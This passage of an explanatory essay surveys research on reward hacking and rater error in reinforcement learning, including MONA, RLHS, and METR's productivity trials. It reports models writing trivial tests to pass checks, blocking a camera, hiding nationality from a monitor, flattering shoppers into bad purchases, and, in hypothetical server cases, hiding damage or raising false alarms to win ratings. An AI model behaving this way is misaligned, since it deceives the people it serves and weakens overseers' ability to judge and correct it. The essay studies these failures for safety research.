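Farquhar and colleagues prove a theorem about these incentives using causal diagrams like those in *Agent Incentives*. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, paths run from an action through every later state to every later reward, so the agent may gain by controlling any of those states. Under MONA, the only paths run from the action through the state it immediately produces to the action's immediate reward and approval. The agent therefore has no incentive to befriend a rater this week so that she marks next week's work more generously.

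The agent still has an incentive to influence the approval it is about to receive. Farquhar and colleagues say that the agent can gain by making a human rater think an action will lead to good outcomes, and that MONA cannot solve sycophancy in individual replies. They also warn that letting the agent explain its action before the rater scores it makes single-step hacking more likely. Developers face a trade-off because the rater may also need the explanation to forecast well.

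Removing an incentive does not guarantee that the behaviour never appears. An agent might stumble on a longer hack because the first step looks good on its own, or pursue one because of a character it acquired elsewhere in training.

### Easy tests and a blocked camera

In the paper's main language-model experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. Another copy of the model scored the tests for validity and correctness, but not for how well they covered the problem. The program's reward depended on how many of these tests it passed. Ordinary training and MONA used the same rewards, but only ordinary training also gave the test-writing step credit for the program's later success.

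With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, such as ones that all had the same right answer. Its programs passed those tests but did badly on a separate set of good tests. The MONA model earned less reward during training but wrote better programs. This pattern appeared across ten runs of each method.

The setting was somewhat artificial. The researchers told the model that it was a bad programmer who should write incorrect solutions. Without this instruction, it would have had little left to learn. The model could also still hack the task in a single step by writing a program that listed the expected answers.

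In the camera experiment, an agent in a small grid earned a point for each of two boxes it pushed into a hole. The designers wanted it to push in only one. A camera ended the episode when it saw a box go in, but the agent could push in both if it first used one to block the camera. The researchers calculated approval from a policy that behaved as intended. The agent pushed in one box when it was trained one step at a time on this approval, but it learned to block the camera when training took later steps into account.

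The researchers then added random errors to the forecasts. The agent now had to look several steps ahead to do the task well, but even with large errors, the researchers could find a horizon that gave good performance without hacking. So the forecasts need not be perfect, but if they are poor, developers have to bring back some of the planning that MONA removes.

### When approval depends on outcomes

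A third experiment shows why the source of the approval matters. A model rewrote a loan application to leave out the applicant's nationality, then made a decision from the rewritten text. The data were built so that nationality always predicted the right answer and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised mentions of nationality. Under ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality in ways the monitor missed, but under MONA training it did not.

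The monitor may have contributed little. The researchers once accidentally reversed the sign of its reward, so the model was rewarded for mentioning nationality, and the results were much the same. They think the model already tended to avoid mentioning it.

They also tried basing approval on an outcome instead of a forecast. A fixed copy of the model finished each application, and they used the quality of its decision as the approval for the rewrite. The hidden use of nationality returned even though training still optimized only one step ahead, because a rewrite could get higher approval by influencing the copy's decision. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that approval should depend on whether a plan seems good to the overseer, not on what happens when someone carries it out.

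They rank ways of producing approval by how much each depends on outcomes. In the safest, the rater asks whether an action would help her finish the job herself. This rules out any plan she could not complete, so they expect it will often be better for her to forecast how useful the action will be if the agent continues. She could also delegate the forecast to a prediction market, but its traders might notice the hidden nationality, expect a high reward and raise the approval without telling her why. Simulated outcomes are riskier, and using the real outcome turns MONA back into ordinary reinforcement learning.

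The safer methods limit what an agent can learn. The paper's example is "Move 37", played by the Go program AlphaGo in 2016, which looked like a blunder to experts but later proved brilliant. A rater who could not see its merits would not have approved it. MONA finds the best policy if given perfect forecasts, and does at least as well as an expert if given forecasts of how that expert would continue. Farquhar and colleagues thought accepting this limit on learning was not worthwhile for the systems of early 2025, because developers could probably still detect and correct their reward hacks.

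### Learned approval in a 2026 extension

In practice, the approval will usually come from an imperfect model of what people want. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, rebuilt the camera experiment so that researchers could exchange one source of approval for another. The options are exact approval, exact approval with random noise, a deliberately misspecified version, a learned version, and a learned version with calibrated probabilities. The learned versions use two simple classifiers, and the approval for an action is

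estimated probability of intended behaviour − estimated probability of hacking

Heath first checked the original result against data that the MONA team had released, then ran short pilot experiments with the new sources.

| Training | Hacking | Intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, released data | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with exact approval, released data | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with the best learned approval, pilot | 0.0% | 11.9% |

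None of the learned versions reintroduced strong reward hacking. But the best one did what the designers wanted in only about one episode in eight, and Heath points out that an agent that fails at nearly everything has little chance to hack. That run lasted 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, and most configurations were run only once. With longer training, the agent might become competent or might start hacking.

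The formula for learned approval also requires examples that someone has labelled as hacking. The experiment therefore does not test the case MONA was designed for, in which the overseer cannot recognise the hack. So far, it shows that an agent can lose most of its usefulness if a learned approximation replaces exact approval, at least when training is short.

### Letting the rater see what happened

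The opposite approach is to let raters see the results before they score. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue that people who rate advice immediately are rating their prediction of how things will turn out, which an assistant can make more favorable by exaggerating. Their method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, uses a language model to simulate what the user would do after the conversation and what would happen as a result. The evaluator gives feedback after seeing this simulated outcome.

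In their main setting, a shopper needs a product with a particular feature, such as a television with 8K resolution. The chatbot can see the features of three products, but the shopper can see at most their prices. Llama-3.1-70B played the shopper, simulated the outcomes and gave the feedback. The researchers used 10,000 comparisons of conversations to train smaller Llama models, some on immediate feedback and some on feedback given in hindsight.

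The shopper's true utility was 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a product without the required feature. A suitable purchase scored up to 1, with deductions for overpaying when price mattered. This scale has a built-in no-action baseline, because a negative average means that shoppers would have done better to buy nothing.

One model trained on immediate feedback received near-perfect ratings from simulated shoppers, but its average true utility was −0.71. At least 71% of its conversations must therefore have ended in an unsuitable purchase. The corresponding model trained with partial hindsight had an average true utility of +0.18 and still received high ratings.

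Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people to shop with one of two trained chatbots. Participants rated the chatbot after deciding what to buy. Those who had bought something then learned whether it had the feature they needed, and everyone rated the chatbot again. Buyers could also return the product, and the researchers counted a return as regret.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
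|---|---|---|
| First rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings were almost the same, so a developer who relied on them would have thought the two chatbots equally good. The results are good evidence that raters can recognize misleading advice in hindsight when the outcome is easy to check. But the test covered only ten shopping scenarios, with invented requirements and prepared replies. People who bought nothing got no new information, so their second ratings could not show whether the chatbot had talked them out of a suitable product.

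### Why a simulated outcome might be enough

Liang and colleagues argue that errors in the simulation do not give the assistant a reason to deceive. Under ordinary feedback, the score depends on what the rater believes after the conversation, which the assistant can change. Hindsight feedback instead depends on an outcome that the simulator predicts. Developers can keep the conversation out of the simulator's prompt, so the assistant cannot use it to cause prediction errors that raise its score.

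This removes the reward for promising features a product lacks, as long as the simulator has accurate product information. But the outcome still depends on the assistant's advice, because the advice affects what the user buys. Suppose the simulator wrongly treats television C as having 8K resolution. The assistant cannot correct that error, but it can exploit it by steering shoppers towards C.

Liang and colleagues also prove that feedback based on a long enough simulation comes close to feedback based on the whole future. If the simulation stops after N steps, the estimated difference between two outcomes is wrong by at most

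γᴺ⁺¹ × (highest reward − lowest reward) / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, this limit is about 1.1 after 20 steps and 0.05 after 50. The result covers only the error from stopping early, not errors in the simulator's predictions.

### Foresight or hindsight

Farquhar and colleagues reject this approach for future systems more capable than people. They accept that hindsight can reduce sycophancy, which is a single-step hack, but argue that it brings back the reward for multi-step hacks. They would rather train on forecasts and deal with single-step hacks in other ways, such as giving raters better tools for checking each action. They also rank a method close to hindsight simulation, in which the overseer finishes the task in a simulator. They object that the agent can nudge the overseer into completing a hack without realising it, much as the chatbot could steer shoppers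 towards television C.

The shop and loan experiments differ in which part of the feedback was unreliable. In the shop, the rater forecast poorly, but the outcome measured success well, so waiting for the outcome helped. In the loan task, the outcome measure was flawed because it rewarded decisions that improperly used nationality, so seeing more of the outcome would only have made those decisions look better. Neither result shows that foresight or hindsight is better in general. To choose between them, a developer would first need to know whether the forecast or the outcome is easier to distort.

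The server assistant can have both problems. If it damages the server and hides the errors, a rater who forecasts from the doctored log still expects a value of 8. A simulation that starts from the server's true condition would show her the damage, and she would rate the action 4. With hindsight, she can therefore distinguish hiding errors from honest repair, which she could not do by subtracting a no-action estimate.

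But hindsight can also reward an assistant for secretly causing a fault on Monday and repairing it on Tuesday. If training scores Monday's change by how the week turned out, and the rater does not know that the change caused the fault, the change gets part of the credit for the repair. Scoring the change by a forecast made on Monday would have given it no credit.

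## Whether raters can tell what would have happened

A rater who waits until Friday can see how the server turned out. She cannot see how it would have turned out if the assistant had done nothing since Monday, and the difference score depends on her estimate of exactly that. For the score to measure what the assistant contributed, three things have to be true:

1. She can estimate the no-action outcome without systematic error.
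2. Any error she does make is the same whatever the assistant did.
3. She judges both outcomes by one standard.

If a rater's estimates are biased, the score is measured from the wrong baseline. This does little harm when the assistant is choosing between two repairs to one server, because the bias adds the same amount to both scores. It does more harm when the assistant can choose which machine to work on. Suppose the rater believes that an old database would fall to 3 without attention, though it would really stay at 6, and correctly believes that a web server would fall to 5. Bringing each one to 7 then scores 4 for the database and 2 for the web server, although the real gains are 1 and 2. Training would therefore steer the assistant toward machines whose decline raters overestimate.

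If the rater's error depends on what the assistant did, the assistant can earn points by causing it, as it did with the false alarm about a crash.

If a rater judges the real outcome by one standard and the imagined outcome by another, the difference between her scores has no clear meaning. Suppose the untouched server would have scored 5 for speed and 8 for security, and the assistant's changes raise speed to 8 but lower security to 5. A rater who weighs the two equally gives both servers 6.5 and sees no gain. But the assistant's report emphasizes speed. If she then judges the real server by speed alone and the imagined one by her usual weights, she awards 8 − 6.5 = 1.5, which matches neither the gain of 3 by speed alone nor the gain of 0 by her usual weights.

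Meeting all three conditions would still not help a rater who cannot see damage that the assistant has hidden.

### Developers who felt faster

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, compared what people believed would have happened without AI with a measurement of it. Sixteen experienced programmers completed 246 real tasks, averaging two hours each, on open-source projects they had contributed to for an average of five years. For nearly every task, a simulated coin toss decided whether the programmer could use AI tools. Most used Cursor Pro, a code editor with AI built in, and the Claude models of early 2025.

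| Source of the estimate | Change in completion time with AI |
|---|---|
| Economics experts, forecast | −39% |
| Machine-learning experts, forecast | −38% |
| The developers, before the tasks | −24% |
| The developers, after the study | −20% |
| Measurement | +19% |

On average, a task that would have taken the developers 100 minutes without AI took them 119 minutes with it, but they believed afterward that it had taken 80.

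The developers had reported their own time for each task, and Becker and colleagues calculated the slowdown from those reports, so the evidence against the developers' belief was in their own records. They were also reasonably good at telling which tasks would take longer. Their forecasts correlated with the actual times at 0.64 when they could use AI and 0.59 when they could not. But they misjudged the difference between doing the same task with and without AI, which is the kind of difference raters must estimate to give a difference score.

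One possible explanation is that AI made the work feel easier. Screen recordings of 74 tasks show that developers using AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it prompting, waiting, checking the AI's output and doing nothing visible. Some said that working with AI took less effort. If they judged time by effort, they may have thought they had saved time. However, Becker and colleagues list trading speed for ease among the factors whose role is unclear.

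The trial was small, and METR (2026), the research organisation that ran it, gives a confidence interval of 2% to 39% for the slowdown. The participants also knew their projects unusually well, and their tools are now well out of date. Based on conversations with developers, METR thinks AI was probably speeding them up more by early 2026. So the slowdown may have gone, but that would not show that people have become better at estimating AI's effect on their speed. Training on difference scores would also reward the tools for making developers overestimate them, which nothing in the trial did.

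Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers about what AI added to their work. The median respondent reported a threefold gain in speed, but three questions about the value of the work produced medians between 1.4 and 2 times. METR had designed two of these questions to produce roughly the same answer, one about a fraction of the value of the respondent's work and one about how long equally valuable work would have taken without AI. The answers differed noticeably, so a rater's no-action estimate may depend partly on how the developers phrase the question.

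Seven people claimed at least tenfold gains on two or more measures of value. METR could inspect public work by two of them and judged both claims overstated. Its own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, and METR weakly favours the explanation that knowing about the earlier trial made their estimates more accurate. But the staff may have overcorrected, and the survey did not measure actual gains against which to check their estimates. METR knows of only one study, the 2025 trial, that has compared self-reports with experimental results for the same people on the same measure.

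One difficulty is that people imagine the wrong alternative. A researcher might have an AI assistant build a dashboard for her data. If she is later asked what would have happened without the assistant, she may picture herself building the dashboard by hand over several days. But it wasn't important enough for that, and she would have skipped it and done something else. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) estimates time savings factors of 1.5 to 13 for seven technical staff on the tasks they did with Claude Code, and treats those figures as a soft upper bound on the real gain for much the same reason.

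### Business owners and trainees

Economists have asked people the same kind of question in large experiments, where a control group shows what the alternative was like on average. McKenzie (2018), in *Can Business Owners Form Accurate Counterfactuals?*, surveyed participants in a business plan competition whose winners received an average of $50,000. Interviewers used a questionnaire, now archived by the World Bank, to ask winners the percentage chance that they would be running a business today if they had not won. They asked people in the control group to imagine that they had won.

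The control group judged fairly accurately how much winning would have raised their chance of operating a firm, though McKenzie warns that this may be because the effect was close to its upper limit, which left little room to overestimate it. The control group greatly overestimated how much the prize would have helped their firms grow. Winners overestimated the prize's effect on both survival and growth. They could see how their own firms were doing, so their mistake was to think they would have done worse without the money than they really would have. A rater who makes the same mistake about how things would have gone without an AI system's help gives the system too much credit.

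The answers also did not show which groups of participants gained most from winning. This matters more for training than the exaggeration does. A uniform overestimate would not change how the cases rank, but a system that used scores like these to learn where to intervene would learn very little about where it is useful.

In contrast, a study of cash grants and training for young people in Africa by the economist Pamela Jakiela and her co-authors found that participants held "remarkably accurate" beliefs about how the programmes affected the kind of work people did. Perhaps people are better at judging whether they would have had a business, or what job they would have held, than at judging amounts. This pattern is loose at best, since McKenzie's winners were also wrong about business survival.

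People who cannot work out what would have happened otherwise may judge by what they can observe. In *Are Program Participants Good Evaluators?*, Smith, Whalley and Wilcox compared participants' own assessments of a large American job-training programme with effects estimated from a randomised experiment. The two were unrelated, though noise in the estimated effects would weaken any real relationship. The assessments did vary with how intensive the service had been, how well participants were doing afterwards, and how much their situation had changed since before the programme. Their later *Are Participants Good Evaluators?* examined this programme and two others that had also been evaluated experimentally.

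A rater who behaved like these trainees would defeat the purpose of the difference score without anyone noticing. If she goes by how well the server is doing now, her answer is no different from raw approval. If she goes by how much it has changed since Monday, she is using the starting state as her baseline, and the assistant gets credit when a traffic spike passes by itself. If she is impressed by how much work the assistant did, a long log of unnecessary maintenance will score better than a single well-chosen fix.

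### When the rater already knows the result

In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and told some of them how it had ended. Those who were told judged that ending more likely, given the account, than those who were not. The effect persisted when he asked them to answer as though they did not know the ending. Psychologists call this hindsight bias.

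Fischhoff's readers were judging an event that they believed had happened, and a rater who imagines inaction is judging one that did not. But if the same tendency carries over, she will move her no-action estimate some fraction h of the way towards the result she has seen:

estimated no-action outcome = V(0) + h · (V(a) − V(0))

D(a) = (1 − h) · (V(a) − V(0))

Suppose the assistant quietly prevents a crash, so that the server is worth 8 when it would have fallen to 2. With h at one half, the rater thinks the server would have been worth 5 without the assistant, so she awards 3 points instead of the 6 it earned. Likewise, a server that the assistant has damaged looks to her as though it was already failing. If h is the same for every action, the actions keep their ranking but the gaps between their scores are halved. The random noise in her ratings stays the same, so developers need about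 four times as many ratings to tell two actions apart.

The value of h is unlikely to be the same for every action. A rater who has watched a fault develop knows that the server was in danger, so her h may be close to zero. The assistant could then let the fault appear before fixing it. If this late repair leaves the server at 7, she compares 7 with 2 and awards 5 points, two more than she gave for preventing the crash. The assistant has then learned to delay repairs until the rater can see the fault, even though she rates honestly and the repair is real.

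Jonathan Baron and John Hershey described a related fault, outcome bias, in 1988. Their participants judged a decision, such as whether to operate on a patient, more favourably when it turned out well, even though the decision-maker had known the same things in either case. This is unfair to an individual surgeon, but it does less harm in training, because results average out to the expected value over enough cases. Averaging is less reliable when disasters are rare. If a configuration change helps slightly 999 times in a thousand and destroys the database once, a few hundred ratings based on results will probably make it look like a good choice. Methods that show raters the outcome before they score, such as RLHS, are subject to both biases, although a rater who did not know the outcome might easily make bigger mistakes.

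### What raters compare with when nobody tells them

Even when nobody mentions a baseline, people seem to rate behaviour against one. In reinforcement learning, the advantage of an action is the value of taking it and then following a policy π, minus the value of following π from the start:

A^π(s, a) = Q^π(s, a) − V^π(s)

The advantage is a difference score whose reference policy, π, is something other than inaction. If π is the system's current policy, the advantage measures how much better the action was than what the system usually does. If π is the best possible policy, the advantage is never positive and measures regret, which is how far the action fell short of the best one available.

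Suppose a server is worth 6 if left alone, 7 after the assistant's usual work, and 9 after the best possible work. A repair that brings it to 8 scores +2 against inaction, +1 against the usual work and −1 against the best possible work.

James MacGlashan and colleagues found in 2017 that people training a simulated dog tended to reward a middling performance if the dog had been doing worse and punish it if the dog had been doing better. Ratings like these drift as the assistant improves, so a repair that earned +1 in March earns nothing by June, when the assistant does it every time. They also give the assistant a reason to keep expectations low, for instance by warning that such repairs usually fail.

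Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, set out three accounts of what a rater does when she compares two clips of behaviour. The standard account in RLHF says that she adds up the rewards in what she saw. A model by Knox and colleagues says that she judges regret, and so takes the best possible behaviour as her reference. Dandekar and colleagues propose that she has in mind a policy she believes the system capable of, π_belief, which gives

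P(clip 1 preferred to clip 2) = σ( α [ Σ γᵗ A^π_belief (clip 1) − Σ γᵗ A^π_belief (clip 2) ] )

where α sets how consistently she chooses. Their example is a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer one inland. The cliff road is better for a perfect driver. A rater who wrongly thinks the car will drive perfectly after training will prefer the clip of the cliff road, and the car will learn to take it and may go over the edge.

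To test whether beliefs about ability affect preferences, they ran a study with simulated driving. One group watched a video of the car driving well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third watched neither. All participants then compared 15 pairs of clips of legal driving, with one faster and one more cautious clip in each pair. Of 259 participants, 146 passed the attention checks, and the analysis used 46 from each group.

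Participants who had seen the crash chose caution more often than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015), but the effect was small (0.31 on a scale from −1 to 1). Neither group differed significantly from participants who had seen no video. The analysis used only answers given with extreme confidence. The paper defends this as a way to remove careless responses, but it also discards a good deal of data. The study shows that a single video can shift preferences, but not how much it would shift them in ordinary work.

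In a separate simulation, the researchers varied how often an agent moved at random in a small grid with cliffs, and how often the simulated rater thought it did. When the agent never moved at random, a rater who knew this produced a policy worth 7.92, and one who thought half its moves were random produced one worth 3.47. When half its moves were random, a rater who knew this produced a policy worth −7.36. A rater who thought the agent never moved at random produced one worth −8.45, because the agent learned to walk too close to the edge. But when 10% of its moves were random, a rater who assumed none were did better than one who knew the rate.

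Dandekar and colleagues also prove that if the rater's belief about the value of one action is off by δ, the trained policy loses at most δ/(1 − γ). For example, when γ is 0.9, an error of 0.5 leads to a loss of at most 5. The proof assumes single-step clips, noiseless preferences and a policy that stores a choice for each situation.

With a no-action baseline, the rater's opinion of the system therefore affects both sides of the subtraction, because when she imagines the assistant doing nothing on Tuesday, she also has to imagine what it would do on Wednesday. Dandekar and colleagues recommend showing raters recordings of the current system before they judge it. They say the recordings must be representative, because leaving out the failures could mislead raters.

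### Running the alternative

Developers can sometimes observe what would have happened without the assistant. If it works in a software environment that they can save and restore, they can copy the server on Monday morning, let the assistant work on one copy and leave the other alone. As with any measured baseline, the assistant then gets no reward for a false alarm. Inspecting both copies can also expose damage that the assistant's log leaves out.

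Copying a server does not copy its users, and a person cannot be restored to an earlier state of mind. A rater who has read the assistant's report will still remember it when she looks at the copy the assistant left untouched, so developers might give the two copies to different people without saying which is which. If a language model does the rating, developers can do better by running the same model twice, once with the report in its input and once without it.

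Outside such environments, developers can withhold the system's action in a random sample of cases and compare averages. To detect a true effect δ when ratings have standard deviation σ, the usual formula gives

cases per arm = 2 · (1.96 + 0.84)² · σ² / δ² ≈ 16 · σ² / δ²

The 1.96 comes from testing at the 5% level, and the 0.84 from requiring an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real. If ratings have a standard deviation of 2 points and the true effect is half a point, developers need 16 × 4 / 0.25 = 256 cases with the action and another 256 without it. Detecting an effect half that size takes four times as many cases.

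Saved environments reduce the number of pairs needed because the two copies of a server have much in common. If the ratings of paired copies have correlation ρ, about 256 × (1 − ρ) pairs are needed, or 26 when ρ is 0.9. Adjusting for the difficulty of each case helps in a similar way. In the 2025 trial, the plain ratio of average times showed a slowdown of 34%, partly because the tasks assigned to AI happened to be slightly harder. The estimate fell to 19% once Becker and colleagues took the developers' own forecasts into account. The developers received $150 an hour for roughly 490 hours of work, so this one comparison cost about $74,000, and the interval around its estimate only just excludes zero.

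What the money buys is a meaningful zero. It does not help developers choose between two repairs, because the no-action average cancels out.

People may also refuse to take part. When METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks, an increasing share of developers did not want to do half of their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI, so the tasks most likely to show a benefit were missing from the data. One participant finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour. The trial estimated that AI reduced completion time by 18% for returning developers (with an interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase) and by 4% for new ones (from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase), but METR considers these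 estimates a weak guide to the true effect.

METR is considering assigning each developer to work entirely with or without AI. This would stop developers from choosing tasks, but would make it harder to recruit people who dislike working without AI and would require more data for the same precision. Measuring the baseline for any assistant that people depend on raises the same recruitment problem, because the more they value the assistant, the less willing they are to be in the group without it.

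### Averages and single cases

Even a perfect trial cannot show what would have happened in the case the rater is scoring, for the same reason that a medical trial cannot show which patients would have lived without treatment. The World Bank's *Research design for impact evaluation* explains that most research designs try to estimate the average effect across a population.

Suppose restarting servers improves half of them by 3 points and harms the other half by 2. The average effect is +0.5, the same as if every server gained half a point. If the assistant receives +0.5 for each restart, it learns to restart every server, including the half it damages. Developers can run separate comparisons for old and new servers, or busy and idle ones, but each kind needs its own 256 cases per arm, and developers may not think to separate the kinds that matter.

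Subtracting the average no-action outcome from a single result has a different drawback, because the average may be wrong for that particular server. If untouched servers average 6 and this one would have stayed at 8 anyway, an assistant that leaves it at 8 scores +2 without improving it. These errors cancel over many randomly assigned servers, though the scores are noisier. If the assistant can pick its servers, it will pick the healthy ones, and the errors will not cancel.

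Rerunning a saved environment comes closer to showing what would have happened in a single case, but small random events can make two runs differ even when the assistant does nothing in either. Repeating the no-action run several times gives an average for this server, which is much better than an average over all servers and probably as close to the single case as anyone can get.

### Other people's estimates, and other machines'

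Where developers cannot run the alternative, they could ask a rater who has not been exposed to the system's influence to estimate what would have happened. A false alarm cannot lower her estimate, and her errors are independent of the system's actions, which protects the ranking of those actions on a given server. But she may still be wrong. The economists and machine-learning experts in the 2025 trial had not used AI on any of the tasks, had read a detailed description of the study, and stood to earn money for accuracy, yet their forecasts were further from the truth than those of the developers in the trial.

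Dividing the work between two raters also brings back the problem of two standards. If one rater has read a flattering report and another who hasn't read it estimates the inaction baseline, flattery again raises the AI's reward, as it did with a measured baseline. Ordinary differences in strictness between raters are easier to handle, because random assignment turns them into noise.

An AI model could forecast the no-action outcome instead. If that model is the system in training, it supplies the number that developers subtract from its own score, so it scores highest by predicting that inaction would lead to disaster. Using a copy of the system is not much safer if the copy's forecasts help determine the rewards that train both.

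A separate forecaster, trained only for accuracy, avoids this. The randomly withheld cases can also serve as its training data, since each one provides a real no-action outcome. The forecaster should see only records from before the action, or the assistant could influence the forecast through what it writes in the log. But if the assistant has run the server for months, it may have already affected all the available records. The forecast is also still an average over servers that looked alike in the data, though it can group them more narrowly than a trial can.

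### Correcting for what the rater believed

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, would leave the rater's mistakes alone and correct for them afterwards. If developers know what she thought had happened, they can treat her score as a verdict on that and not on what really happened. The paper assumes that she cares about certain features of an outcome and gives each a weight:

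true value = Σ (strength of each feature) × (its weight)

her score = Σ (strength she believes it has) × (its weight)

Suppose a rater reviewing computer code gives a score of 2 to a valid program and −3 to a valid program with a security hole that she spots, so the weight on security holes is −5. She misses the hole in a third program and gives it a 2. An algorithm that treated this score as accurate would learn that security holes sometimes do not lower a program's score. Developers who know that she missed the hole can treat the 2 as her score for a program without one and work out that the third program should score −3.

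This works only if she notices at least one hole. If she misses them all, her scores are consistent with any weight, including a positive one that would reward the system for writing insecure code. Lang and Forré prove more generally that developers can recover the true values whenever the rater's beliefs about the examples together span all the combinations of features that can actually occur.

Developers could apply the same correction to a false alarm. If they know that the message convinced the rater that an untouched server would crash, they can treat her high score as a measure of how much she dislikes crashes, not as evidence that one was coming. They can then use that dislike to evaluate what the untouched server would really have done. But they have to learn what that was from another source, because modeling her beliefs recovers only her values.

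Lang and Forré accept that nobody can specify a person's beliefs exactly. They show that a broader model is enough if it can represent everything the true one can and still leaves no ambiguity about the person's values, and they suggest building one from the internal representations of large AI models. Their work is theoretical, with small, hypothetical examples. For manipulation, the hard part would be predicting how a rater will respond to messages no system has sent her before. Wherever the model of her beliefs doesn't detect that a message has misled her, the system keeps the reward for it, and training will favour messages of that kind.
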